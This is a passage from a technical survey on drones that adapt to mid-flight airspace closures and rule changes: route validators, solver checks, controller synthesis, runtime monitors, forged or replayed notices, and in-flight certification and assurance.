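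However, the formal model lets the station send a new set of commands only after the drones have confirmed the previous set, and it does not include communication failures. Under this model, if one confirmation were lost, the station could not send any more routes, even to order drones out of a closed zone.

On an office computer, the validator checked 400 routes with 25 positions each, or 79,800 pairs of routes, in less than 10 seconds. If only one route changes, the validator needs to compare it with the other 399. This is a 200th of the work and should take about 0.05 seconds, well within the 6 seconds available.

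Bogdiukiewicz and colleagues also want the validator to handle restricted airspace, but their formal work covers only the distance between aircraft. A check for no-fly zones would need its own proof, after which new zones could be added as data without another proof. The check would also have to include the transition rule, because a validator that rejected every route touching a closed zone would reject even the exit route of a drone already inside one.

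Because the routes include times, engineers could solve this by giving the zone a start time 30 seconds after the notice. The validator would then accept a route that leaves the zone in time and reject one that stays. The closure would have to apply immediately to drones outside the zone, or one could take a 25-second shortcut across the landing site.

### Checking every layout before take-off

Engineers can also try to check all possible zones before the flight. Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, do this with an *SMT solver*, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions, or proves that there are none. They leave the positions and sizes of the obstacles and no-fly zones as unknowns and ask:

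Is there a permitted layout, and a flight through it, in which the mission fails?

The solver searches for a permitted layout in which the drone's policy fails. If it finds one, it returns the layout and the flight as a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the policy succeeds in every permitted layout.

The model drone moves through a three-dimensional grid by at most one cell in each direction per step. Its fixed policy is to head for its destination, climb over obstacles and step sideways to avoid no-fly zones, which extend to every height. The mission fails if the drone enters a zone, hits an obstacle, runs out of battery or doesn't land at its destination within a set number of steps.

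A single query can cover many zone layouts. For one set of ranges in the paper, a zone's corner has 31 possible positions in each direction and each side has three possible lengths. That makes 31 × 31 × 3 × 3 = 8,649 possible zones, or about 75 million ways to place two. Simulating each layout separately would take far longer than running the single query.

The tests used one to four obstacles and one to four zones, on grids from 25 to 125 cells along each side. The longest proof listed took 1.84 seconds on the smallest grid and 16.43 seconds on the largest. Finding a counterexample usually took less time, at most 3.04 seconds on the largest grid. On three of the five grids, one query reached the ten-minute limit.

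These results are limited because the proofs cover layouts in which the obstacles and zones lie away from the drone's normal route. In the example that Ul Ain and colleagues explain, every zone begins at least 38 cells from one side of the grid, while the drone never goes more than 28 cells from that side, so it never has to avoid anything. When the zones could lie across or near the route, the solver found a failure in every query listed for the three largest grids. The study shows that a solver can quickly distinguish harmless closures from dangerous ones, but not that this policy can steer the drone around a zone in its way. An operator could still use the method before a flight to find out which closures would require a different plan.

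The zones in the model also stay the same throughout the flight, and the start and destination must lie outside them, which excludes the drone in the ambulance example. If the engineers dropped the requirement on the start and destination, the solver would report a failure at step 0. To cover a closure during the flight, they would have to add its timing as another unknown and replace "never inside" with the transition rule, which would make the query larger. Ul Ain and colleagues leave changing surroundings to future work.

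The grid causes a smaller inaccuracy. The solver checks only the cell where the drone ends each step, so a diagonal step could cross the corner of a zone without counting as a violation.

### Changing a monitor's rules in flight

No list of possible closures is complete, so a monitor may need a rule that nobody loaded before take-off. The monitors written in RTLola and Copilot have fixed specifications. Sieber, Vieira da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Rule-Based Verification of Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, instead store the rules in an *ontology*, a machine-readable collection of terms, facts and if–then rules. A term might be "drone of class C3", an EU weight and equipment class, and a fact might be "this drone is at 130 metres". One rule reads roughly as follows:

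IF a drone belongs to class C3 AND its altitude is above 120 metres, THEN it is causing minor harm.

During the flight, the drone updates the facts, and a reasoning program tests the rules after each update. A rule can combine several kinds of facts. For example, German law allows drones over an outdoor swimming pool only outside its opening hours, so the program compares the drone's position with the pool's outline and the current time with the opening hours.

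An operator could in principle add a rule during the flight, because each rule is an entry in the collection and not compiled code. In the tests, however, Sieber and colleagues loaded all the rules before take-off, and only the facts changed. New facts would be enough for many closures, since a general rule against flying in closed zones needs only the outline of the new zone. But the pool rule names one particular pool, so a second pool needed its own rule.

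In one test, a real six-rotor drone flew over a field where the team had marked out an imaginary pool. It entered this zone at 10 a.m., the monitor warned the operator, and the operator ordered the drone to land immediately. By then it had flown further in, and it landed inside the zone. At a real pool, it might have landed among the swimmers. The operator could also have sent the drone to a prepared landing point or ignored the warning.

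Sieber and colleagues did not measure how long the monitor took to process the facts. They say speed was not their aim and that a large set of rules and facts slows the reasoning. They assume the operator takes 2 to 3 seconds to react, a figure from research on air traffic controllers. At 15 metres per second, the drone flies another 30 to 45 metres in that time. They suggest an earlier warning, with a stopping margin like the one at the fence. This would have helped at the pool, but it can't help a drone that is already inside the zone when it closes.

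The zone data can also be wrong. Sieber and colleagues take the outlines from Germany's official platform, which they prefer to the alternatives, but they found parts of it incomplete or out of date.

A new rule may also require readings from before it arrived. For example, the monitor may have discarded the readings it needs to check a new limit on the drone's average speed over the last two minutes. It would then have to collect two minutes of new readings before it could give a verdict. If an authority shortens the deadline for leaving a zone from 30 to 20 seconds when a drone has already used 25, the monitor will report a violation at once unless the new rule exempts drones already on their way out.

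### Building a new controller during the flight

The drone may need a decision policy that fits the new rules to leave a closed zone. *Controller synthesis* constructs one automatically from a model of the surroundings and a list of properties. The policy satisfies the properties by construction, so it needs no separate check against the same model. If no such policy exists, the synthesis program reports that. The model distinguishes events the controller can choose, such as "go to cell 4", from events it can't, such as "arrived in cell 4".

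*A Case Study in Recovery of Drones using Discrete-Event Systems* (2026) applies synthesis to a simulated drone that switches between normal flight and recovery. The synthesised part determines which mode and grid cell are allowed, and a conventional controller computes how to fly there. Engineers can replace either part with few changes to the other.

Replacing a policy in flight is more complicated than building one on the ground, because the drone keeps moving during the calculation. Nahabedian, Uchitel and colleagues had earlier developed a method that treats the replacement as a synthesis problem of its own. It could handle only prohibitions, so Zudaire and colleagues extended it to goals such as "keep visiting both areas". The new controller has to meet four conditions:

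1. The old prohibitions hold until the controller declares them ended.
2. The transition rule holds throughout.
3. The new rules hold from the moment the controller declares them in force.
4. After the new controller takes over, it eventually makes both declarations and any necessary change to the drone's software.

The synthesis program also produces a table that links every state of the old controller to a starting state of the new one. Suppose a drone is carrying parcels 1 and 3 to location C when the operator changes the destinations. If the new controller is ready before the drone arrives, it starts in the state "carrying 1 and 3, heading for C", and the drone keeps both parcels for their new destinations. If the drone has already delivered them and picked up parcel 2, the new controller starts in the state "carrying 2, heading for A". The same controller handles both cases, so nobody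 has to predict how long the calculation will take.

Goals from the old mission, such as delivering a parcel, lapse at the handover unless the transition rule preserves them. This helps when the drone has to abandon a delivery to leave a closed zone. But if the operator still wants the parcel delivered, the new mission or the transition rule has to include that goal.

The standard transition rule requires either the old or the new rules to be in force at every moment:

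□ ( old rules ended ⇒ new rules in force )

Requiring the drone to follow the old rules until it adopts the new ones leaves no gap, but sometimes the drone can't meet this requirement. Zudaire and colleagues give the example of a grid with two columns, where the old rules forbid the right column and the new ones forbid the left. The drone is in the left column, so it can't adopt the new rules there, and it can't move to the right column without breaking the old ones. With no requirements during the change, the drone could drop the old rules and fly anywhere before adopting the new ones. They instead permit a gap but confine the drone to the two cells at the bottom of the grid until the new rules are in force.

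They also tested such a change on a real flight. A small quadcopter was patrolling at a height of 1.5 metres over an area divided into 163 cells, each 10 metres wide. During the flight, the operator set new patrol areas and moved the no-fly zone. The drone was inside the new zone when the new controller ended the old rules. The controller flew it out and only then put the new rules into force. In between, the transition rule kept the drone away from two local obstacles.

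This case is very close to the ambulance example but, like VEC123's diversion property, had no deadline. A controller that took a long detour out of the zone would also satisfy the four conditions. To enforce a 30-second deadline, engineers could limit the number of cells the drone may cross and establish the maximum time each one takes. This would make the model larger.

Zudaire and colleagues tested four changes:

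| Change of mission | Aircraft | Cells | Time to build the original controller | Time to build the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patrol areas and a new no-fly zone | real quadcopter | 163 | 0.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Smaller survey area because the battery is draining too fast | simulated aeroplane | 1,251 | 0.5 s | 1.8 s |
| Fire lookout becomes a close survey | simulated quadcopter | 1,834 | 0.3 s | 36.8 s |
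| Patrol becomes a search for red objects | real quadcopter | 48 | 0.4 s | 15 s |

The number of cells does not predict the time well. In the two missions with the most cells, the controller went through them one at a time with the same few instructions, so the model didn't have to represent each cell separately. The fire mission took longest, possibly because it had the most complex transition rule.

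A laptop on the ground built the controllers and sent them to the drone. In the ambulance example, where 6 seconds are available, 7.4 seconds would be slightly too long. A faster computer could make up the difference, but the times don't include writing the new rules. It might be better for the drone to begin a prepared exit manoeuvre immediately, while the computer builds a controller for the rest of the mission.

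A drone may also have to wait for a suitable moment to make the change. If the new mission uses a different grid, Zudaire and colleagues allow the change only in areas that both grids cover. In the search for the missing person, the drone can't load the image-processing software while the camera is in use. Macktoobian and Wonham (2022), in *Automatic Reconfiguration of Untimed Discrete-Event Systems*, work backwards from the states that permit a change to determine whether a system is guaranteed to reach one from wherever it is when the user orders the change. When this is guaranteed, the system will get there in a finite number of steps, but the method doesn't limit how many seconds that takes.

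All these guarantees concern cells and events, so they rely on the lower-level controller to fly the drone accurately from one cell to the next. *A Parametric Model for Near-Optimal Online Synthesis with Robust Reach-Avoid Guarantees* (2025) tries to narrow this gap with a method for building controllers for autonomous aircraft during operation. The method guarantees that the aircraft avoid danger and reach their goals despite sampling and rounding errors.

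### Conflicting and forged rules

Two authorities can also create the toy drone's conflict between leaving a closed zone and landing where it is. Suppose air traffic control orders the drone to leave the circle while the police order every drone in the street to land immediately. A synthesis program would report that no controller can satisfy both orders, but someone still has to decide which authority takes precedence.

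Under U-space law, the operator has to comply with the current flight authorisation, so a mission order can't override a closure. When providers process authorisation requests, they give priority to special operations, such as police and rescue flights, and treat requests of equal priority in the order they arrive. This ranking decides which drone gets the airspace, but not which of two orders to the same drone prevails.

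To apply any ranking, the software needs more than the outline of the zone. A complete machine-readable notice might look like this:

| Entry | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer and rank | air traffic control, above the operator | resolves conflicts |
| Version and time of update | version 7, 14:02:10 | exposes an old notice that arrives late |
| Validity | from now until further notice | shows when the rule applies |
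| Area | circle with a radius of 400 m, from the ground up | defines "inside" |
| Transition rule | leave within 30 seconds or land at an approved point | covers drones already inside |
| Digital signature | a code that only the issuer can produce | exposes forgeries |

The European Commission's regulation requires providers to state when they last updated their airspace information and to include a version number, a period of validity or both. Policy Cards, a format proposed for AI agents in general, put permissions, prohibitions and obligations into a machine-readable file. A common format makes it easier to compare rules from different authorities, but the authorities still have to agree on which rules take precedence.

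U-space providers must also use a common secure protocol and protect the information they exchange. A digital signature can show who issued a notice and that nobody has altered it since, but an attacker who steals the issuer's key can sign false notices. An attacker could also record a genuine message that reopens a zone and send it again during the next closure. The signature would still be valid, so the drone must also check the version number or the period of validity.

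An attacker may find it easier to block a notice than to forge one. A drone that never receives notice of a closure will keep flying under the old rules. To prevent this, the service could send a signed "no change" message every few seconds, and the drone could go to its landing point if the messages stopped. However, a weak radio link could also interrupt the messages and make the drone land, and every additional landing carries some risk. Bogdiukiewicz and colleagues list communication failures and security as unsolved problems for their route validator.

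A false reopening could send the drone into the path of the air ambulance, whereas a false closure usually just interrupts a delivery. Designers could therefore make the drone obey a closure at once but require confirmation through a second channel before it re-enters a zone. However, an attacker who forged closures could force a whole fleet to land.

### Legal judgements that are hard to write as properties

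Some legal duties become properties once someone supplies a number. Under the U-space regulation, providers must confirm "without unjustified delay" that a flight may start. A regulator could define this as 10 seconds. But a longer delay may be justified during a power cut and not on an ordinary day, and a single limit can't cover both cases.

Other duties require someone to weigh competing interests. Under EASA's guidance, air traffic control should let drones finish their flights unless this would postpone the closure "inappropriately". Whether a two-minute delay is too long depends partly on how urgently the patient needs the air ambulance. Operators must also choose landing points where a drone can land quickly without endangering people. A car park may be suitable at night but not on market day, and a map doesn't show how many people are there.

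Engineers can leave such a judgement to a person and use the result as a fact. For example, the air traffic controller could mark each closure as urgent or not urgent:

□ ( (urgent closure received ∧ inside) ⇒ ◇≤30s ¬inside )

□ ( (other closure received ∧ inside) ⇒ ◇≤5min ¬inside )

The engineers can then verify the drone's response to both kinds of closure before the flight, while the controller remains responsible for choosing the right kind. This works only if a person can make the judgement in time. If the drone has 6 seconds to choose between crossing the playground and missing the deadline, the operator probably can't assess the situation and reply. The engineers would have to set a priority before the flight, without knowing whether children will be in the playground.

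## Proposals for renewing approval during operation

A drone with six seconds to leave a closed zone can't ask an authority to approve its new route. It flies under an approval given before take-off, based on assumptions about the aircraft and its surroundings. Researchers have proposed ways to check during operation whether this approval still holds.

### What an approval means

*Certification* is an independent body's decision that a system complies with the regulations that apply to it. Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, call it a legal rather than a scientific assessment. A certificate means that an aircraft legally counts as safe enough and that the remaining risk is acceptable, but it doesn't guarantee safety. For many small drones, the authority approves the operation instead of the design, using the same kind of judgement.

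*Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) divides the basis for approving a system into claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. A claim might be that a delivery drone almost never lands on a person, and the evidence might include test flights and a model-checking result. A document that sets out all three is called an *assurance case*. Older standards for aviation software prescribe the tests and documents but leave most of the argument unstated.

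For airliners, a common target is that each catastrophic failure condition occurs at most once in a billion flight hours. Rushby shows where this number can come from:

100 aircraft × 3,000 hours a year × 33 years ≈ 10⁷ flight hours

10 systems × 10 failure conditions each = 100 conditions

1 / (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per condition and hour

Engineers can measure software failure rates directly only down to about one in a thousand. For lower rates, the authority has to judge how well the engineers designed and checked the software, so a later design change weakens the basis for the approval.

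According to Fisher and colleagues, certification usually assumes that engineers can list the hazards beforehand and that the list stays the same for the life of the system. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) write in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* that most conventional processes also assume complete and fixed requirements. Alves and colleagues point out that current safety assurance relies on airline pilots being able to take over when automation fails. A drone that nobody is watching lacks that protection.

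Aviation accepts some changes in flight. Jacklin's older NASA paper, *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, mentions gain scheduling, in which a controller switches between settings that engineers prepared for different flight conditions. When Jacklin wrote, controllers that learn in flight had not reached commercial service because nobody had decided how to certify them.

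The three proposals below differ in how much they move from the ground into operation:

| Proposal | What moves into operation | What stays on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Just-in-time certification | some of the verification | the models and the decision about acceptable risk |
| Self-certification | a comparison of the drone's condition with its certified limits | the limits and any new certification |
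| Dynamic assurance cases | measurements of confidence and risk | the safety targets and the decision to redesign |

### Just-in-time certification

Rushby's argument has four steps:

1. Before a flight, engineers have to consider every state the system might ever reach. During the flight, only the states it can reach from the present one matter, and perhaps only those within a short time.
2. Engineers already trust tools such as model checkers at design time. Closely related tools can build monitors and controllers during operation.
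3. Each component publishes a model of its behaviour and of what it needs to work safely. Engineers show beforehand that these models, or the methods that produce them, are accurate and fit together.
4. If the models are accurate and the tool is sound, the behaviour it constructs is safe. The tool could also produce a proof for a separate program to check.

The first step is convincing when a system has many possible configurations but uses only one. The configuration data for an airliner's shared computers can run to 50,000 lines. A program could check the configuration it is about to install instead of testing every possible one. The check would happen on the ground, where a few minutes' delay does little harm.

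A drone that checks only the next 30 seconds may judge a route safe, then find after 40 seconds that it can't reach a landing site on its remaining battery. The check therefore has to require, as a safety filter does, that the route ends where the drone still has a working fallback. Rushby also calls the computation needed to build a full controller "formidable". The software could instead choose among prepared strategies, or start from a safe default and improve it for as long as time allows.

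The third step depends on components that can describe their own condition. Rushby's example is a sensor that reports a range instead of a single number and widens the range when conditions are poor. Suppose three sensors measure a drone's distance to a fence, and at most one is faulty:

- sensor A: 48 to 52 metres
- sensor B: 49 to 54 metres
- sensor C: 70 to 72 metres

The true distance must lie in at least two of the ranges, so it is between 49 and 52 metres. A drone that needs 45 metres to stop can continue. In general, this method needs 2f + 1 sensors to tolerate f faulty ones. It fails if one cause, such as reflected GPS signals, produces errors in two sensors at once.

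Rushby's separate proof is a good way to make the checker itself easier to verify. Finding a safe route may take a long search, but checking a finished proof is usually much easier. Engineers could then concentrate on verifying the small program that checks proofs, since an error in the large program that produces them would at worst lead to a proof that fails. However, the small program can check proofs only against the published models. If those models overstate how hard a heavily loaded drone can brake, the program can approve a route that crosses the fence even though the proof is correct.

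Rushby would move to the drone only the calculations that a computer can perform, leaving human judgements to people on the ground. An authority would still have to decide beforehand which models, tools and risks are acceptable. The drone would then be applying an existing approval to a new case, so "certification" overstates what it does in flight.

### Assumptions that a monitor can miss

In a second paper, Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, proposes monitoring the assumptions themselves. The assurance case takes the form

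A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

which means that requirement R follows from the design S and the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. This resembles the formula of Calinescu and colleagues, but it lists the assumptions about the world one by one, so engineers can give each its own monitor. For a delivery drone, A₁ might be "the wind is below 10 metres per second" and A₂ "the drone can brake at 3 metres per second squared".

Violating an assumption isn't always dangerous. For example, strong wind matters less to a drone that is already on the ground. Rushby therefore suggests responses that range from recording the violation to starting a recovery.

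Three airliner incidents that Rushby describes show what can go wrong:

- **Boeing 777, near Perth, 2005.** A navigation unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its software assumed at most one. The autopilot then responded to essentially random data. A monitor for this assumption would have had to recognise the faulty accelerometers, which isn't always possible.
- **Airbus A340, over Europe, 2005.** Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The computer in charge calculated the right commands but couldn't send them. Checking its detailed requirements wouldn't have helped, because the requirements were at fault. A monitor for a broader rule, such as "the pumps run at least once an hour", might have caught the problem.
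- **Airbus A300, American Airlines Flight 903, 1997.** The display system treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset itself. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the pilots lost their instruments while trying to regain control.

The A300 case shows the risk of giving every monitor the power to act. A drone thrown about by a gust could likewise reject accurate readings as impossible and shut down the sensor it needs most.

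For assumptions that nobody wrote down, Rushby suggests recording how the software behaves in tests and raising an alarm when it behaves differently in service. The alarm may indicate a fault or just a situation the tests didn't include. Ending the flight at every alarm could cause many unnecessary landings, so Rushby prefers to log the event when an untested situation is the more likely explanation.

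### A drone that compares itself with its limits

Fisher and colleagues propose a more modest approach, which they call *self-certification*. The drone checks whether it is still within the bounds it was certified for. If it has left them or is about to, it acts to keep the problem from getting worse. They don't expect the drone to recertify itself for the new situation.

The argument is that if the original certification identified the conditions for safe operation, engineers can put them into a *safety model*. A *self model* describes the drone's components and what each should be able to do, and health sensors keep it up to date. If both models are accurate, software can compare them and detect when the drone no longer meets the conditions for safe operation.

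Fisher and colleagues give the example of a drone that must send its flight status to the operator at least once a second:

□ ◇≤1s send(status)

The self model contains the rule

antenna works ⇔ (drone can send ∧ drone can receive)

where ⇔ means "if and only if". When a health sensor reports damage to the antenna, a monitor concludes that the drone can't send and that it has therefore broken the requirement. The decision software then looks for another way to communicate. If there is none, it may have to land.

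The conclusion doesn't follow from the rule. A broken antenna means the drone can't send *or* can't receive, so it may still be able to do one of them. Fisher and colleagues mention this possibility a few lines later, when the decision software assesses how serious the failure is. Modeling the transmitter and the receiver separately would prevent the monitor from raising a false alarm when only the receiver fails. Limits are easy to write down slightly wrongly, even in a two-line example.

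Real safety documents are much longer. Fisher and colleagues planned to write the monitors by hand because extracting them automatically from large, informal documents would be extremely complex. Language models could now write first drafts of the monitors, but their errors in translating requirements would matter here too.

The drone can easily detect a sensor that reports too rarely, as DLR's GPS monitor does. A sensor that sends wrong values at the right rate is harder to detect, and a hazard missing from the safety model is harder still. When the crane went up in Tolleson, every component of the two delivery drones could have been working and every listed condition met.

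Fisher and colleagues recommend formally verifying each monitor, which is feasible because monitors are simple. They also propose model checking the whole system in a simulated environment where any component can fail at any time, although this adds to the state space explosion.

A new permission rule would also require someone with the authority to change the safety model to send the drone an update, because that model comes from the original certification. Otherwise the drone would keep checking itself against the old limits.

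### Confidence during a taxi run

Self-certification, as Fisher and colleagues describe it, gives a yes-or-no answer, but a drone often cannot determine its own condition with certainty. A *dynamic assurance case* includes measurements that update the confidence in its claims. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) tested part of this idea on a simulated unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway. A camera on the wing films the centreline, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from it, and a conventional controller steers.

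The claim is that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline. Its true position is uncertain, so the software calculates a probability:

1. It divides the width of the runway into nine intervals, seven of which lie within the 2-metre limit.
2. It combines the camera image, the network's estimates, the earlier positions and a warning about unfamiliar images. This gives a probability for each interval.
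3. It adds up the probabilities of the seven inner intervals. It also predicts the position up to six steps ahead, about 2 seconds in total.
4. If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the claim no longer holds.
5. Depending on the result and the state of the aircraft, it sends the command "continue", "slow down" or "stop".

A *dynamic Bayesian network*, a model of how uncertain quantities influence one another over time, performs these calculations. The team chose the 30% threshold with help from its industrial partners, to balance the risk of leaving the runway against that of stopping too often. The threshold therefore depends on a judgement about acceptable risk, which an authority would have to approve.

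Asaadi and colleagues compared this model with the neural network's own estimates. The first three rows of the table concern a different neural network from the last two.

| Simulated conditions | Violations the neural network recognised | Violations the Bayesian model recognised | False alarms from the Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 07:30 | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Clear, 10:15 | 87% | 100% | 0% |
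| Overcast, 07:30 | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Clear, 11:45 | 20% | 80% | 2% |
| Overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 99% | 20% |

The last row is the strongest evidence for a separate check, because the neural network missed almost every violation there and the Bayesian model found nearly all of them. But the Bayesian model would also have raised an alarm in a fifth of the cases where the aircraft was within the limit, and in clear weather at 11:45 it missed one violation in five.

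The trigger may also fail to stop the aircraft when the model cannot estimate its position. Asaadi and colleagues say that the model assigns equal probabilities to the possible positions when the data are unlike anything used to build it. If that means one-ninth for each interval, the two outer intervals have a combined probability of 2/9, or 22%, which is below the 30% needed to trigger a stop. Engineers could prevent this by also making the aircraft stop when an image is unfamiliar.

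Engineers can easily handle a change in the limit if they prepared for it. The team also calculated the probability for a limit of 1.43 metres, which falls on the edge of an interval, so the program adds up five intervals instead of seven. A limit of 1 metre would fall inside an interval, so it would require a new model.

The program that supervises the neural network also needs checking. Asaadi and colleagues tested their model's accuracy but left verifying its software to future work. They argue that the model is simple enough for inspection and formal verification, which is plausible for the links between its variables. The part that interprets camera images is harder to verify because it consists of 280 decision trees learned from data.

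### Risk measured over many runs

Some problems become visible only over many runs. An operator might relax a safeguard to get aircraft off the runway sooner, see no accidents and relax another. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, call this gradual loss of safety *practical drift*. Their worked example uses invented numbers for an aircraft taxiing on a wet runway at dusk in poor visibility.

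One safeguard disconnects the neural network when the aircraft strays too far. It worked in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. Denney and Pai would accept at most two failures in the next ten taxi runs. The operator then lets the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts, and it fails four times in ten runs. Pooling the results gives

(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 71%

The same data raise the estimated frequency of hidden runway markings from 5% to 6.7%. Together, these changes increase the probability of leaving the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 taxi runs, about 1.5 times the approved level. The risk category stays "low", but the increase is visible in the ratio. If the operator also delays emergency braking, the probability reaches 24 in 100,000 and the category rises to "medium", which violates the safety target. Denney and Pai describe this as a tenfold increase, but it is fifteen times the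 approved level.

At that rate, an aircraft would leave the runway about once in 4,200 runs. An operator could therefore see no accidents for a long time, but would see the safeguard failing much earlier. This is the best argument for measuring safeguards as well as accidents.

However, ten runs are too few to show much. Suppose every run calls on the safeguard and it still works 75% of the time, as approved. There is a 47% probability that it would fail at least three times in ten runs and set off the trigger, although nothing had changed. The probability of at least four failures is 22%.

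The result also depends on which runs the operator counts, because a safeguard would look more reliable with every run in which it wasn't needed if those runs counted as successes. Denney and Pai treat the six runs without a failure as successes, but they also assume that the markings were hidden only four times, so the safeguard may not have been needed in the other six. If it failed all four times it was needed, the pooled result is 24 / 36, or 67%.

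The slides *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) connect the results to decisions. If the risk rises but stays below the target, the operator can improve the safeguard or accept the risk. If it exceeds the target, the design is probably unsafe and needs a new assessment, and in most such cases the slides also call for operation to stop. These decisions belong between missions, which is also when Asaadi and colleagues prefer to revise the written argument, because its purpose is to convince people. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024), by NASA researchers, proposes linking the assurance case to the software that operators already use to monitor a mission.

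### Who answers for a wrong decision

In regulation, self-certification normally means that a manufacturer declares its own product compliant. Fisher and colleagues extend the term to the drone, which would act "on behalf of the manufacturer". This suggests that the manufacturer would be responsible if the drone wrongly decided that it was still within its limits, but they don't work out the legal consequences.

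Just-in-time certification could make responsibility harder to trace. Suppose a drone hits a fence because a sensor reported a range that was too narrow. The sensor's supplier may be at fault, but so may the company that assumed at most one sensor would fail. In the taxiing example, the operator chose to relax the safeguards, so it would be hard to blame the manufacturer alone.

Courts and regulators would have to settle such cases. Engineers can help by recording which models, limits and measurements the software used for each decision. This record would also show whether the drone had received a new rule before it acted.

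### What regulators accept in late 2026

Existing documents support parts of these proposals, but none gives drones general permission to renew their own approval. In the company paper *GURU* (November 2026), Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues describe the main aviation texts on machine learning as concept papers, roadmaps and a process standard still in development. They find that these texts agree on independent checks and human authority but "are not one certification regime".

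ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes F3269, a practice for using runtime assurance in aircraft that contain functions too complex to verify fully. This approach comes closest to allowing changes without repeating all the approval work, because the safety argument can still hold after such a function is retrained. But F3269 is voluntary, so an authority has to accept its use and the conditions for later updates.

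The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work with them. It is written for models that engineers train and freeze before use, so it gives no route to approval for a drone that learns in flight. A retrained model is a new version that needs new evidence. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on a first regulatory proposal for AI in aviation.

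The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for developing and certifying aviation products that use machine learning, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. EUROCAE and SAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA that August, gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but Grosvenor and colleagues still described the standard as in development in November. Until an authority recognises a final version, developers can't rely on it to make changes without review. EUROCAE also plans a separate report for June 2027 on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

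The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which is trained before use and then fixed, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The roadmap sets out plans and doesn't authorise changes to approved aircraft. The FAA has also been cautious with its own systems. Grosvenor and colleagues report that it introduced an AI-supported airspace management system in September 2026, with air traffic controllers still responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

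Regulators are much more open to changes in permission rules than to changes in decision policies. When a U-space provider updates a flight authorisation mid-flight, the drone doesn't need a new design approval if its approved software and procedures can handle the change.
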